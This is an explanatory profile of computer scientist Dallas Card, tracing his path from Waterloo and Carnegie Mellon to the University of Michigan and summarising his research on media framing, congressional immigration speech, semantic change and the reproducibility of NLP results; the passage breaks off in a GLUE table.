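# Dallas Card: career and research, from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Michigan

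## Who is Dallas Card, and what path led to the University of Michigan?

Dallas Card is a computer scientist from Toronto who teaches at the University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI). He works in machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from examples, and natural language processing (NLP), which builds and studies computer systems that handle human language. Much of his research applies these tools to computational social science, the study of society with large datasets and computational methods. He joined UMSI in January 2022 as an assistant professor, the usual starting rank for professors in the United States. His UMSI faculty profile, *Dallas Card*, still listed him as Assistant Professor of Information in June 2026.

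Most of this work follows an approach that social scientists call text as data, which uses statistics to study large collections of documents as evidence about society. In *Text as Data*, an introduction for economists, Gentzkow, Kelly and Taddy start from the fact that digital text records a growing share of human communication and culture. A typical project begins with a corpus, a collection of texts assembled for study. People read a sample and add annotations, which are labels such as "economic argument" or "hostile tone". The researcher uses the sample to train a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, and then runs it over the hundreds of thousands of texts that are too many to read. Newer projects may also use a large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large amounts of text that can answer prompts in ordinary language. Card has spent a good part of his career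 studying how each of these steps can go wrong.

### From Waterloo to Carnegie Mellon

The fullest account of Card's path to Michigan is *Meet Dallas Card* (2022), an interview UMSI published when he arrived. Card began in systems design engineering at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. It was a core engineering program, but unusual in teaching students to break systems into components and look for what electromechanical and social systems have in common. He was not much interested in the jobs his classmates were taking, and he went on to a master's in international development studies, where he worked more as a social scientist. The interview doesn't include dates for either degree or the name of the university that awarded the master's.

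Back in Toronto, Card took a research job at the Hospital for Sick Children. He worked for a psychologist who used MRI brain scans and EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, to study child development, particularly developmental disorders. Card had no strong background in the subject and helped with whatever technical problems came up in the MRI work. Working alongside doctors and physicists, he gained experience with large datasets and statistical analysis. By his account, the job convinced him that he wanted a life in research.

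Moving from brain scans to documents is a smaller step than it looks, because both can be represented as long rows of numbers. Counting the words in a document produces a row of thousands of numbers, most of them zero. Gentzkow and colleagues point out that the statistics of text are close to those used for other data with very many variables, such as data in computational biology.

Card described his choice of machine learning for the doctorate as part of a "pendulum process between the technical and social". His career did swing between engineering, development studies and a hospital laboratory, though people tend to see more pattern in their careers afterwards than there was at the time. Machine learning had a core of method, would let him collaborate with a wide range of people, and was relevant to a problem he could see coming, decision-making at scale. It was not yet fashionable, and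 he says he "sort of lucked into" the boom.

### The doctorate, 2013 to 2019

Card entered the doctoral program at Carnegie Mellon University in 2013 and earned his degree in its Machine Learning Department. His adviser was Noah Smith, an NLP researcher then on the Carnegie Mellon faculty. According to Smith's CV, Card held a postgraduate scholarship from NSERC, Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. Card proposed his thesis on September 20, 2017, and defended it on August 7, 2019.

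In 2015, two years into Card's degree, Smith moved to the University of Washington in Seattle, where he is now vice provost for artificial intelligence. Card remained a Carnegie Mellon student. *Neural Models for Documents with Metadata* (Card, Tan and Smith, 2017) and *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2018) both list a Pittsburgh address for Card and a Seattle one for Smith, but people don't always work at the address on their papers. Several of Card's co-authors in the later doctoral years, including Michael Zhang, Suchin Gururangan and Maarten Sap, were students at Washington. The public record doesn't show how much time Card spent in each city.

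When Card arrived, Smith was already running a project on framing, the way a writer stresses some aspects of an issue over others. The US National Science Foundation supported it with $750,000 from 2012 to 2015, and Smith's partners on the grant were Amber Boydstun, Justin Gross and Philip Resnik. All four co-wrote the earliest paper in Card's publication list, which introduced the Media Frames Corpus, a set of annotated news articles, in 2015. In a profile for UMass CSSI, the computational social science institute at the University of Massachusetts, Gross, a political scientist, says the collaboration aims to combine close human reading of texts with machine learning, so that people and computers each do what they are better at.

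Card's thesis was titled *Accelerating Text-as-Data Research in Computational Social Science*, according to the alumni list of Noah's ARK, Smith's research group. Several of his other papers from those years fit the title closely and suggest what he wanted to accelerate, but this is an inference, because his homepage does not show which of them became chapters.

Topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a corpus into themes without human labels, usually ignore who wrote a document, where it appeared and when. A researcher who wanted to include such facts typically had to derive a new algorithm to fit the model. Card and colleagues built a general neural framework that accepts this kind of information directly, so that researchers can try out alternative models quickly, and demonstrated it on news articles about US immigration. They acknowledged that a model that predicts unseen text well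 may produce themes that make less sense to a reader, so the user has to balance the two.

Another obstacle was the cost of annotation. In 2019, Gururangan, Card and two colleagues designed a lightweight method for researchers with few labeled texts and little computing power. The system first learns from unlabeled documents of the kind under study, then passes what it learned to a classifier as input. *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations* (2018), an earlier paper by Card and Smith, addressed a need specific to social science. A political scientist often wants to know what share of all articles carries a label, rather than the label on any single article. Card and Smith argued that nearly all existing methods for estimating such shares rest on an assumption that fails for many problems, especially where the labels come from human annotators. They proposed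 a simple method that emphasizes calibration, meaning that among texts to which a classifier gives a 70 percent chance of carrying a label, about 70 percent should carry it.

Faster research is not much use if nobody can tell why a classifier chose a label. The deep weighted averaging classifier, from the paper with Zhang and Smith, is an attempt to deal with that. An ordinary neural classifier turns a text into a short list of numbers and then converts the list straight into probabilities. Card and colleagues kept the network and replaced only the last step. Their model treats the list of numbers as a position in space, measures the distance *d* from the new text to every training text, and lets the training texts vote:

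probability of a label = (total weight of training texts with that label) ÷ (total weight of all training texts), where each weight is exp(−*d*²)

Suppose there are only three training texts. Two are labeled "positive" and lie at distances 0.5 and 1 from the new text, and one is labeled "negative" and lies at distance 1.5. Their weights are about 0.78, 0.37 and 0.11, so the probability of "positive" is about 92 percent. A user who doubts the answer can read the nearest training texts and judge whether the resemblance makes sense.

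The design also helps detect texts that fit none of the classifier's categories. A conventional classifier must divide 100 percent among its categories even for such texts, as when a model trained on political news receives a recipe. Card and colleagues set aside some labeled texts for comparison. For each possible label, they compute the share of those texts that fit their own true labels no better than the new text fits that label. The highest share is the prediction's "credibility", and a low value means that even the best label fits poorly. In their experiments, the design did not noticeably reduce accuracy or worsen calibration. The paper concedes that the design does not explain why the network places two texts close together. It helps most when users may inspect the training data, as they often can in social science but much less often when the data are private.

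### Stanford and the move to Michigan

After Carnegie Mellon, Card became a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, with ties to the Stanford NLP Group and the university's data science institute. He worked with Dan Jurafsky, who studies language with computational methods, and Dan McFarland, a sociologist, according to Stanford Data Science's profile *Dallas Card*. The profile gives no start or end date for the post, but it must fall between his thesis defense in August 2019 and his move to Michigan in January 2022. The same page links to a 2020 profile of Card, which suggests that he was there by that year. His first papers with Jurafsky also date from 2020, including one on statistical power, the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect.

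UMSI (2021) announced the Michigan appointment that October, naming Card, Sabina Tomkins and Jeff Sheng as its three new assistant professors for the academic year. An information school studies how people and institutions produce, organize and use information, and it hires from both computing and the social sciences. Card said in the 2022 interview that this mixture was "by far the most attractive feature" and that he could not think of many other places with so many academic backgrounds in one department. Teaching was another reason, because he thought students in more traditional computer science departments risk learning the technical side without considering its wider implications. He was speaking to his employer's website, where a new hire would be expected to praise the school, but the people he has published with, before and since, support what he said about valuing a mix of backgrounds.

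### Collaborators, students and service

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for NLP, keeps an online archive of papers called the ACL Anthology. Card's author page there lists ten papers with Smith, five with Jurafsky and four with David Jurgens, his most frequent co-author during his Michigan years. These counts leave out work published elsewhere, such as a study of immigration in US political speeches that he wrote with the economists Leah Boustan and Ran Abramitzky, among others. Card has also kept his ties to political science. In January 2026 he announced on his homepage a book on media storms, which are sudden surges of news coverage. He had contributed to it alongside Boydstun, Jill Laufer and Smith.

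He calls two people there his students. Benjamin Litterer works with Card and Jurgens on news and podcasts, and was first author of two papers at the ACL conference in 2025. Lavinia Dunagan wrote a paper with Card on religious rhetoric in speeches to the US Congress, and was due to present it in Luxembourg that December.

Card's professional service is mostly in two research communities, those around the conferences ACL and FAccT. The Association for Computing Machinery runs FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, where computer scientists meet lawyers, philosophers and social scientists to discuss the social effects of automated systems. Card presented the weighted averaging classifier there in 2019, when it was still called FAT*, and he lists himself as a member of its steering committee from 2023 to 2026. His short biography mentions a best short paper nomination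 at ACL in 2019 and a distinguished paper award at FAccT in 2022.

The other community is NLP, particularly the part that deals with social science. Card co-organized the NLP+CSS (computational social science) workshops in Mexico City in 2024 and, with Anjalie Field, Katherine Keith and Julia Mendelsohn, at ACL 2026 in San Diego. The *Proceedings of the Third Workshop* (2019) gives the purpose of the series as making NLP techniques standard practice in computational social science, which is close to the title of Card's thesis. He was also a senior area chair for the main ACL conference in 2026, helping oversee the reviewing of papers in a subfield, and he handled publicity for EMNLP, another large NLP conference, in 2025. He also reviews for journals such as *Political Analysis* and *Philosophy and Technology*.

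### Three research interests

In the 2022 interview, Card named three research interests. The one closest to his doctoral and postdoctoral work was analyzing text, especially historical and political text, to learn about people and society. He gave the example of speeches in Congress, which have been recorded in a fairly consistent form for more than a century, so researchers can trace how politicians' ideas about immigration changed.

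He was also interested in how science is practiced, and in whether machine learning results are reliable and can be reproduced by other researchers. When UMSI asked why this mattered so much to him, Card said that research involves a great many people, and that much of it serves to train them as well as to produce knowledge. He said the work should be as useful as possible to the wider community, and that many fields had had trouble with failed replications and samples that were too small. He wanted papers and the code behind their results to be open to everyone, with a clear account of what the researchers did. He had recently begun to study which qualities machine learning researchers emphasize when they present their work, to learn what the field values.

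His remaining interest was what happens when people use these systems in the real world. He raised technical questions, such as how a system should communicate uncertainty and how anyone can know when it is reliable. He was equally concerned with how people use a machine's output in their own decisions.

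## What has Card learned about politics, news and language from text?

Card's published work on society through text starts with framing. In the debate over same-sex marriage, both advocates and opponents may try to make the public see the question as mainly one of politics, law or ethics. An article can frame an issue without taking sides, since even a neutral-sounding one has to leave most things out. Political scientists traditionally studied framing by listing the frames for one issue and then reading many articles to see which frames they used. The results could be rich, but because each list was made for a single issue, it was hard to compare the framing of immigration with that of tobacco.

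### A common set of frames

Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2014), in *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues*, proposed 15 framing categories general enough for any policy issue. They are economics, capacity and resources, morality, fairness and equality, legality, policy prescription, crime and punishment, security and defense, health and safety, quality of life, cultural identity, public opinion, politics, external regulation and reputation, and "other".

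A year later, in *The Media Frames Corpus*, Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015) applied the categories to articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage from 13 US newspapers, nearly all published between 1990 and 2012. Nineteen undergraduates marked every category they found in an article, highlighted the passages that signaled each one, and chose one "primary frame" for the whole article. They worked from versions cut to about 225 words, with the newspaper, author and date removed.

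The team began with about 4,100 articles each on immigration and smoking, and only one student read most of them. It then moved to 6,298 articles on same-sex marriage, with at least two readers for each. Finally, it returned to immigration with firmer guidelines, covering 5,549 articles, some of them new. Counting each article once, the corpus holds roughly 16,000.

Card and colleagues measured agreement among the students with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Agreement on the primary frame of immigration articles was significantly higher in the last stage than it had been for the same articles in the first. Better guidelines and training are the likely reason, but nearly the whole team had also changed, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. For highlighted passages, alpha was only 0.08 to 0.23. That measure is harsh because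 it squares the number of characters by which two highlights fail to overlap. When two students marked the same reference to cultural identity in a *Denver Post* editorial but one started 50 characters earlier, the penalty was 2,500.

In the last stage, pairs of students also met to settle their disagreements over the primary frame. To test this step, Card and colleagues gave the disputed articles to a second pair, and the two pairs' final choices agreed with an alpha of 0.78. The test was generous because the second pair could see the original choices, and every article on which the first pair had agreed from the start counted as a match.

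The corpus keeps the remaining disagreements between annotators as evidence of how different audiences read the same text. This is reasonable, but the average number of frames per article ranged from 2.0 for one student to 3.7 for another, and a gap that large probably reflects highlighting habits as much as differences in interpretation.

### A topic model that knows who wrote what

Using 15 fixed categories requires a researcher to decide in advance what to look for, but a topic model derives themes from the text. SCHOLAR, the neural topic-modeling framework that Card built with Tan and Smith, can also use facts about each document to shape those themes.

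An ordinary topic model starts from a table of word counts, with a row for each document and a column for each word. It infers two smaller tables that together approximately reproduce the large one. The first gives the probability of each word in each topic, so "judge" and "appeals" have high probability in a "courts" topic. The second gives the proportion of each topic in each document.

SCHOLAR can take in a fact such as an article's date either as a covariate, which influences the words directly, or as a label, which the model has to predict from the topics. With a covariate, the model gives every word in the vocabulary a score for each document:

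η = *d* + *θB* + *cB*₁ + (*θ* × *c*)*B*₂

Here *d* is the log of the word's overall frequency in the corpus, *θ* is the document's mixture of topics, and *B* holds the amount by which each topic raises or lowers each word's score. The covariates are *c*, and *B*₁ holds their direct effects. The last term covers every pairing of a topic with a covariate, so a newspaper's slant can affect the vocabulary of border stories and court stories differently. The model exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to 1 to give word probabilities.

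A neural network called the encoder estimates a document's mixture of topics from its word counts, covariates and labels. To fit the model, software draws a sample from that estimate, measures how well the formula predicts the document's words (and its label, if it has one), and adjusts both the encoder and the formula to improve the predictions. The software computes these adjustments automatically, so a researcher can change the formula without deriving a new algorithm.

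Card and colleagues tried the model on about 4,000 immigration articles annotated as pro- or anti-immigration. With tone as a covariate, the anti-immigration version of a topic about the border patrol stressed "patrol", "border", "agents" and "boat", while the pro-immigration version stressed "died", "desert" and "bodies". For a population topic, the anti-immigration words included "jobs", "illegals" and "taxpayers", and the pro-immigration words included "newcomers" and "hispanic". These word groups look a good deal like frames, although the model was not given a list of frames. When the team added year of publication, the model produced similar vocabularies for neighboring years without any information about their order.

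The accuracy tests were more mixed. In sorting 50,000 movie reviews into positive and negative, SCHOLAR reached 86 percent with the rating as a label, compared with 64 percent for the older supervised topic model. But logistic regression, a standard classifier that doesn't use topics, reached 87 percent. SCHOLAR's advantage is that it gives researchers readable themes with little loss of accuracy. *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024) starts its discussion of models that use metadata with SCHOLAR, then covers later models that also use images or networks of linked documents.

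### Media storms and podcasts

Besides framing, or how the news covers an issue, Card has studied how much coverage an issue gets, particularly during media storms, which can last for weeks.

In *When it Rains, it Pours*, Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2023) developed a model to identify pairs of articles about the same story. They used it to group nearly two years of articles from local and national online outlets into stories, then identified the media storms among them. A typical storm peaked within the first few days, faded slowly and lasted at least two weeks. The median storm was covered by 74 outlets. Storms about expected events, such as trial verdicts, built up more gradually. Litterer and colleagues also found support for the older idea that outlets influence one another's choice of stories during a storm.

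*Catching fire in the news*, a short book by Boydstun, Laufer and colleagues (2026), examines why one event sets off a media storm and a similar one doesn't. Card is the third of its four named authors. According to UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, the investigation originated with Boydstun, who wanted to know why George Floyd's murder in 2020 drew so much more coverage than earlier police killings of unarmed Black men. The research began with about 100,000 articles on six policy issues, collected for the framing project.

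The team then confirmed 75 storms in five major newspapers. To count as a storm, coverage had to rise by at least 150 percent from one week to the next, reach at least 100 articles, and stay high for a week. For 43 of these storms, they found a similar event that had not become a storm. For example, they paired the loss of the *Titan* submersible with a migrant shipwreck off Messenia in Greece. They concluded that a storm needs "heat" (a newsworthy event), "fuel" (an issue already on people's minds) and "oxygen" (free space on the news agenda and people outside the press who spread the story). Every storm rated high on all three, and every non-storm was weak on at least one.

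A result this clean should raise some suspicion, because Boydstun and colleagues derived the three conditions from the same events they then rated. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. They don't offer the scheme as a way to predict storms, and it would have to work on new cases before it could be used that way.

Podcasts were harder to study because they are audio and come from many separate hosts. *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* (2024), which Litterer, Jurgens and Card presented at ACL in 2025, describes transcripts of 1.1 million episodes. The collection includes most English-language podcasts available through public feeds in May and June 2020. It also includes audio features and speaker changes for 370,000 episodes. The team used software to infer the names of hosts and guests, then mapped which shows shared guests. The two months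 fell early in the Covid-19 pandemic and included the protests after Floyd's murder, so the mix of topics may not be typical of podcasts in other years.

### Immigration in 140 years of speeches

Corpora like these cover short periods, and pollsters only began asking Americans about immigration in the 1960s. Records of congressional speeches go back to the nineteenth century. In *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches*, Card, Chang and colleagues (2022) used these records to study how attitudes toward immigrants have changed. They started with more than 17 million congressional speeches from 1880 to 2020, found about 200,000 on immigration, and added presidential communications from the same period.

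Only about 1 percent of speeches concern immigration, so the team used keywords to pick passages for annotation. Five research assistants labeled 7,626 of them and judged 3,643 relevant. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.76 for relevance but only 0.48 for tone (pro-immigration, anti-immigration or neutral). The team combined the labels using a statistical model that allowed for each annotator's leanings. They then trained RoBERTa, a neural language model, further on congressional speech and then on the combined labels to classify every speech.

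The classifiers were about 90 percent accurate on relevance and 65 percent on tone. The accuracy on tone is poor for judging what a particular senator thought, but it matters less for an average over thousands of speeches, as long as the errors don't lean in different directions in different eras. There is decent evidence that they don't. Most errors confused neutral with one of the extremes, and the human labels alone showed very similar trends. Classifiers trained separately on the earlier and later speeches also gave similar results for the years in between.

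Card and colleagues measured average tone as the percentage of pro-immigration speeches minus the percentage of anti-immigration ones. It was negative from 1880 to 1940. The hostility was already four decades old when the Emergency Quota Act passed in 1921, and presidents had vetoed a series of restrictive bills during that time. Tone rose steadily from 1940 until the end of the 1960s, and it has been positive on average in nearly every Congress since the early 1950s.

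The parties began to separate in the late 1970s, but Republicans in Congress stayed neutral or positive on average until the early 1990s. By the end of the period, Democrats were more positive than they had ever been, and Republicans were about as negative as the average member of Congress in the 1920s. Most modern presidents have been more favorable than Congress. Donald Trump was the exception, and the first modern president to be more negative than the average member of his own party. Card and colleagues advise more caution about the presidential results, which rest on less text and on classifiers trained on a different kind of speech.

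An earlier study of congressional language by Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy found that the parties diverged on immigration only after 2000. But it measured how easily one can guess a speaker's party from their words, and parties can disagree long before they use different words.

To see what lay behind the tone, the team built word lists for 14 frames. A century ago, the parties hardly differed in how they used these frames. In the last two decades, Republicans have placed more emphasis on crime, legality, threats, deficiency and metaphors of floods or tides, while Democrats have placed more on family, victims, contributions and culture. Since the late 1970s, the gap in tone between speeches mentioning Mexican immigrants and those mentioning Italian immigrants has been roughly as wide as the present gap between Republicans and Democrats. Politicians now frame Mexican immigrants much as their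 predecessors framed Chinese immigrants during the exclusion era, with heavy emphasis on crime, labor and legality.

Word lists miss language that only hints at a comparison. A speaker who talks of "dumping" immigrants on the country treats them as cargo without using the word. To detect such language, the team used BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words. In each sentence that mentions immigrants, they blanked out the mention, as in "the tendency of ___ to flock together". BERT then gave the probability of every word that might fill the gap, and the team added up the probabilities of words for animals, cargo, disease, floods, machines and vermin. A high total means the sentence sounds as if it is about one of those things.

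By this measure, Republicans used significantly more dehumanizing metaphors than Democrats over the last two decades. Such metaphors were also slightly but significantly more common in speech about Chinese immigrants in the earlier period, and about Mexican immigrants in the recent one, than about Europeans. Three of the researchers checked the measure, for the animal category only, by judging whether an animal word would fit in a sample of the gaps. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.59, and their ratings correlated strongly with the model's scores (*r* = 0.73). The method measures how a sentence sounds rather than what its speaker wants, so someone protesting against the "herding" of immigrants into stockades would also score high.

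The study doesn't establish why attitudes changed. Humanitarian language became more prominent from the 1940s, which fits the view that reactions to the Nazi genocide contributed to the change. A legislator's tone was weakly related to public opinion in the same state, and tone in the House did not differ between election and non-election years. Card and colleagues leave open whether politicians led public opinion or followed it. The party comparison also excludes about 15 percent of the speeches because they have no named speaker or party.

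### Do people keep the word meanings they grew up with?

BERT's predictions for a missing word also show what the word meant. If the likely substitutes for "articles" in a sentence are "items" and "goods", the speaker meant objects, and if they are "stories" and "reports", the speaker meant journalism. In a 2023 paper of his own, Card used such substitutes to measure how far words had changed in meaning. The method did better on average than earlier ones on the standard test sets, and readers can inspect the substitutes.

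*Semantic change in adults is not primarily a generational phenomenon* (Kamath, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used substitutes to study how changes in meaning spread. Card was the last of the five authors and credited Gaurav Kamath, a linguist at McGill University, with leading the project. Linguists have two simple accounts of language change. In the generational account, people keep the habits of their youth, and the language changes as younger people replace older ones. In the other, everyone changes at about the same time. Linguists often rely on the generational account when they compare old and young speakers today and treat the old as a record of the past. Most of the evidence for that account comes from pronunciation.

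Congress is one of the few places where researchers know the exact date of millions of utterances and the age of each speaker. The team used 7.9 million speeches from 1873 to 2010, by members aged 25 to 100. They chose about 100 words that seemed to have changed, had BERT list the ten likeliest substitutes for each use, and grouped substitutes that tended to appear together. Each group stood for a sense. After dropping senses whose share of a word's uses had barely moved, they had 163 senses of 81 words. For each one they fitted this model:

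probability of the sense = σ( *f*(year − *α* × age) + *β* )

The curve *f* follows the rise or fall of the sense over time, *β* allows for differences between speakers and sessions of Congress, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. If *α*, the number of interest, is 0, the curve does not depend on age and speakers of all ages change together. If it is 1, the curve depends on year minus age, which is the speaker's year of birth, and the change is generational.

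The average *α* was 0.13, with a 95 percent interval from 0.10 to 0.16. A 60-year-old was therefore about two and a half years behind a 40-year-old (20 × 0.13 = 2.6), whereas the generational account predicts a lag of 20 years. Among the statistically significant estimates for individual senses, 90 percent fell between −0.09 and 0.39, which would put the 60-year-old between about two years ahead and eight years behind. Older members were slightly ahead in calling countries "satellites", for example. A more flexible model, which let age and year interact in any way, fitted the data about equally well.

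*Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting Diachronic Language Change* reports a similar pattern from word-association tests. People of all ages linked words in ways that best matched usage from the most recent decade, although the match was weakest among those aged 50 to 90 and the measure was not very reliable.

In a statement from McGill University, the researchers said that politicians "usually aren't the most socially representative group of language speakers". Congress also has no teenagers, who tend to start linguistic changes. Kamath and colleagues also raise the harder problem that a sense may become more common because the world has changed rather than the word. When the Soviet bloc became a subject of debate, members of every age had reason to talk about satellite states, and most of them probably knew the expression already. Cases like that would make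 adults look quicker to adopt new meanings than they are. The finding that older members kept up with their colleagues is solid, but how much they had to learn to do so is less certain.

### The English of the founders

Changes in meaning have legal consequences in the United States, where some judges and scholars interpret the Constitution by what its words meant when it was written. Scholars increasingly look for that meaning in large collections of eighteenth-century text. Most of these studies use the Corpus of Founding Era American English (COFEA), counting words and classifying examples by hand.

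In *Meaning Variation and Data Quality in the Corpus of Founding Era American English*, Card (2025) applied newer language models to terms from the Constitution. He also found problems with the corpus's metadata and with the quality of its optical character recognition, which turns scanned pages into text. These problems can mislead legal scholars, because a search will miss a misread word and a misdated document may count as evidence about the wrong period.

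Card also compared change over time with variation among texts of the same period. This matters for the legal question because if writers in the 1780s used a term in several ways, finding the most common use doesn't establish what the framers meant by it. The paper also discusses the limits of language models for this purpose, so it doesn't give lawyers a simple replacement for counting words.

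## How has Card tested whether research results can be trusted?

Card usually checks the measurements in his studies of text, for example by using human ratings to test the scores for dehumanizing language. He has also written a series of papers about such checks across whole fields. The early ones are about how NLP researchers compare models, and the later ones are about whether social scientists can rely on LLMs as measuring tools.

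### The hidden cost of a good score

NLP researchers usually argue that a new model is better than an older one by comparing their scores on test data that wasn't used to train either. Before testing, each team chooses settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes with each correction. Teams tune these by training many versions of the model, scoring each on a separate "validation" set and keeping the best. The more versions a team trains, the higher its best score is likely to be. If a team trains 100 versions of its own model and five of its rival's, a reader who sees only the two test scores can't tell whether the model or the tuning made the difference.

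Dodge, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers also report expected validation performance, the best validation score someone should expect, on average, from a given number of tuning trials. This takes no extra computing, because the team already has the scores. Suppose it has run *B* trials with randomly chosen settings and sorted the scores from lowest (*v*₁) to highest (*v*_B). The estimate for a budget of *n* trials is:

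expected best score = sum over *i* from 1 to *B* of *vᵢ* × [ (*i*/*B*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*B*)ⁿ ]

The part in square brackets is the probability that *vᵢ* is the highest of *n* scores drawn at random from the list. If three trials scored 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and a reader can run only two, the probabilities are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, so the expected best score is 0.844. A paper that reported only the 0.90 would lead this reader to expect too high a score.

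In one of their case studies, Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of two classifiers that sorted movie reviews into five levels of sentiment. The neural network's best score was 40.5 percent, and logistic regression's was 39.8. But with fewer than 10 trials, logistic regression was likely to do better. It also trained in under two seconds, while the network took 39. In a comparison of three ways to represent words, one did best with less than two hours of running time, another with around a day and the third with ten days.

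Dodge and colleagues also estimated how much tuning published results had required. They needed 55 trials and about 18 days on a graphics processor to match the reported score of BiDAF, a well-known question-answering model whose original paper had not reported its tuning. These figures are only a rough guide to how much computing BiDAF's developers used, since Dodge and colleagues had to guess the range of settings to search, and people who know a model well can skip many bad settings.

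Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee a fair comparison, because researchers already know from experience which settings suit a popular model. Dodge and colleagues conceded that there may be no simple way to make comparisons fair, and they asked for better reporting rather than more experiments. A conclusion is still safe if the better model had the smaller tuning budget, since a larger one would not change the result, but if it had the larger budget, the result is ambiguous.

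### A dispute over the formula

*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had already proposed reporting the expected best of *n* runs, so the basic calculation was not entirely new. Tang, Lee and colleagues challenged the 2019 version within a year, in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020). The 2019 formula draws scores with replacement, so it can pick the same trial twice, and the second pick adds nothing. In the example above, three of the nine possible draws are repeats. Without replacement there are only three pairs, whose best scores are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.90, and the average rises from 0.844 to 0.867.

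Tang and colleagues proved that the original estimate is too low on average and that the version without replacement is not. In their simulations based on real tuning results, this error made the average estimate rank two document classifiers in the wrong order. Confidence intervals built with the bootstrap, a common resampling method, should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time, but for a budget of 20 trials they did so only about 70 percent.

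Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that bias is only part of the error, because an estimator that is right on average can still vary widely from one set of trials to the next. They added a third estimator, which allows repeats but ignores the order of the draws. It gives 0.833 in the example. In their simulations, the unbiased estimator varied most, the new one varied least but had the largest downward bias, and the original had the smallest average squared error.

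They then ran 100 real trials each of a neural network and a simpler linear model. The network was better at every budget. When they repeatedly drew 15 to 30 of these trials to imitate a smaller study, the unbiased estimator picked the wrong model more often than either biased one. Card and his co-authors therefore recommended keeping the original formula.

This evidence is narrower than the recommendation because it comes from a single pair of models and the test used the whole budget, with *n* equal to *B*. In that case, the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed, so the experiment mostly shows that picking a winner by its one best run is risky. Bias can still mislead when it affects one model more than the other, as in Tang and colleagues' example.

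In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) showed that single-line estimates can fail without warning and contradict each other when there are too few trials, and derived exact confidence bands for the whole curve. A band is more useful to a reader than either formula alone because it shows when the trials aren't enough to tell which model is better.

### From recommendation to required form

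*Show Your Work* ended with a checklist of what authors should report. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from the 2018 EMNLP conference against it, and none reported every item. About three-quarters gave at least some of their best settings, but only 10 percent gave the number of tuning trials.

In 2020 the main NLP conferences introduced a checklist based on this work, and authors had to fill it in to submit a paper. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analyzed 10,405 responses from four conferences. Authors reported eight of ten items more often than in the 2018 sample, though rates barely changed between 2020 and 2021. Only 46 percent said they linked to their code. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because authors described their own work in the checklist, while the 2018 figures came from people reading the papers. Submissions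 that answered "yes" to every item were also accepted less often than the general trend predicted, and Magnusson and colleagues suspected that some of those authors had answered only to complete the form.

The checklist later became part of a broader one that also covers ethics. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined the broader checklist's use in 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025. In the main conference, about 45 percent of the explanations for a "no" were missing or had ten words or fewer. Length is a crude test, since "we trained no models" is a complete answer. In 281 of 1,809 checklists, authors answered "no" to a general question and then "yes" to a follow-up that depended on it, which is harder to excuse. Questions about reproducibility fared better than those about ethics and social impact.

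### Are the tests big enough?

Even when both teams tune equally hard, one model may score higher because the test happened to include questions that suited it. A larger test raises an experiment's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found that NLP experiments often fall short of that level.

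Low power also exaggerates the effects that researchers find. Card and colleagues imagined two dialogue systems, A and B, where 65 percent of all people prefer B. A survey of 100 people would detect the preference more than 80 percent of the time, and a survey of 25 only about 30 percent of the time. In the smaller survey, at least 18 people (72 percent) must choose B for the result to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so every significant result in B's favor overstates its lead.

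Card and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare two models' accuracy on the same test items. The test is based only on the items that exactly one model gets right. If *a* is the number that only the first model gets right and *b* is the number that only the second gets right, the test statistic is (*a* − *b*)² ÷ (*a* + *b*). A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level.

Suppose two models disagree on 10 percent of items and differ by 2 points in accuracy, so that one alone is right on 6 percent of items and the other alone on 4 percent. With 1,000 items, the expected counts are 60 and 40, which give a statistic of 4.0, just above the threshold for significance. Random variation will often put the statistic below that threshold, so the power is only about 52 percent. With 2,000 items, the expected counts are 120 and 80, the statistic is 8.0, and the power is about 81 percent.

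*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) provides what is needed to approximate the smallest difference in accuracy that a test can detect with 80 percent power: 2.8 × √(share of items on which the models disagree ÷ number of items). For the models above, that is 2.8 points with 1,000 items. If they disagreed on only 2.5 percent of items, it would be 1.4 points. Two versions of the same model tend to disagree on fewer items than two unrelated models, so they are easier to tell apart when the gap in accuracy is the same.

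Card and colleagues applied this reasoning to GLUE, then a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. For each task, they estimated the smallest detectable gain over the best model of May 2020 and compared it with the average gain in papers that had claimed a new record.

| GLUE task | Test items | Smallest detectable gain (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
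| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

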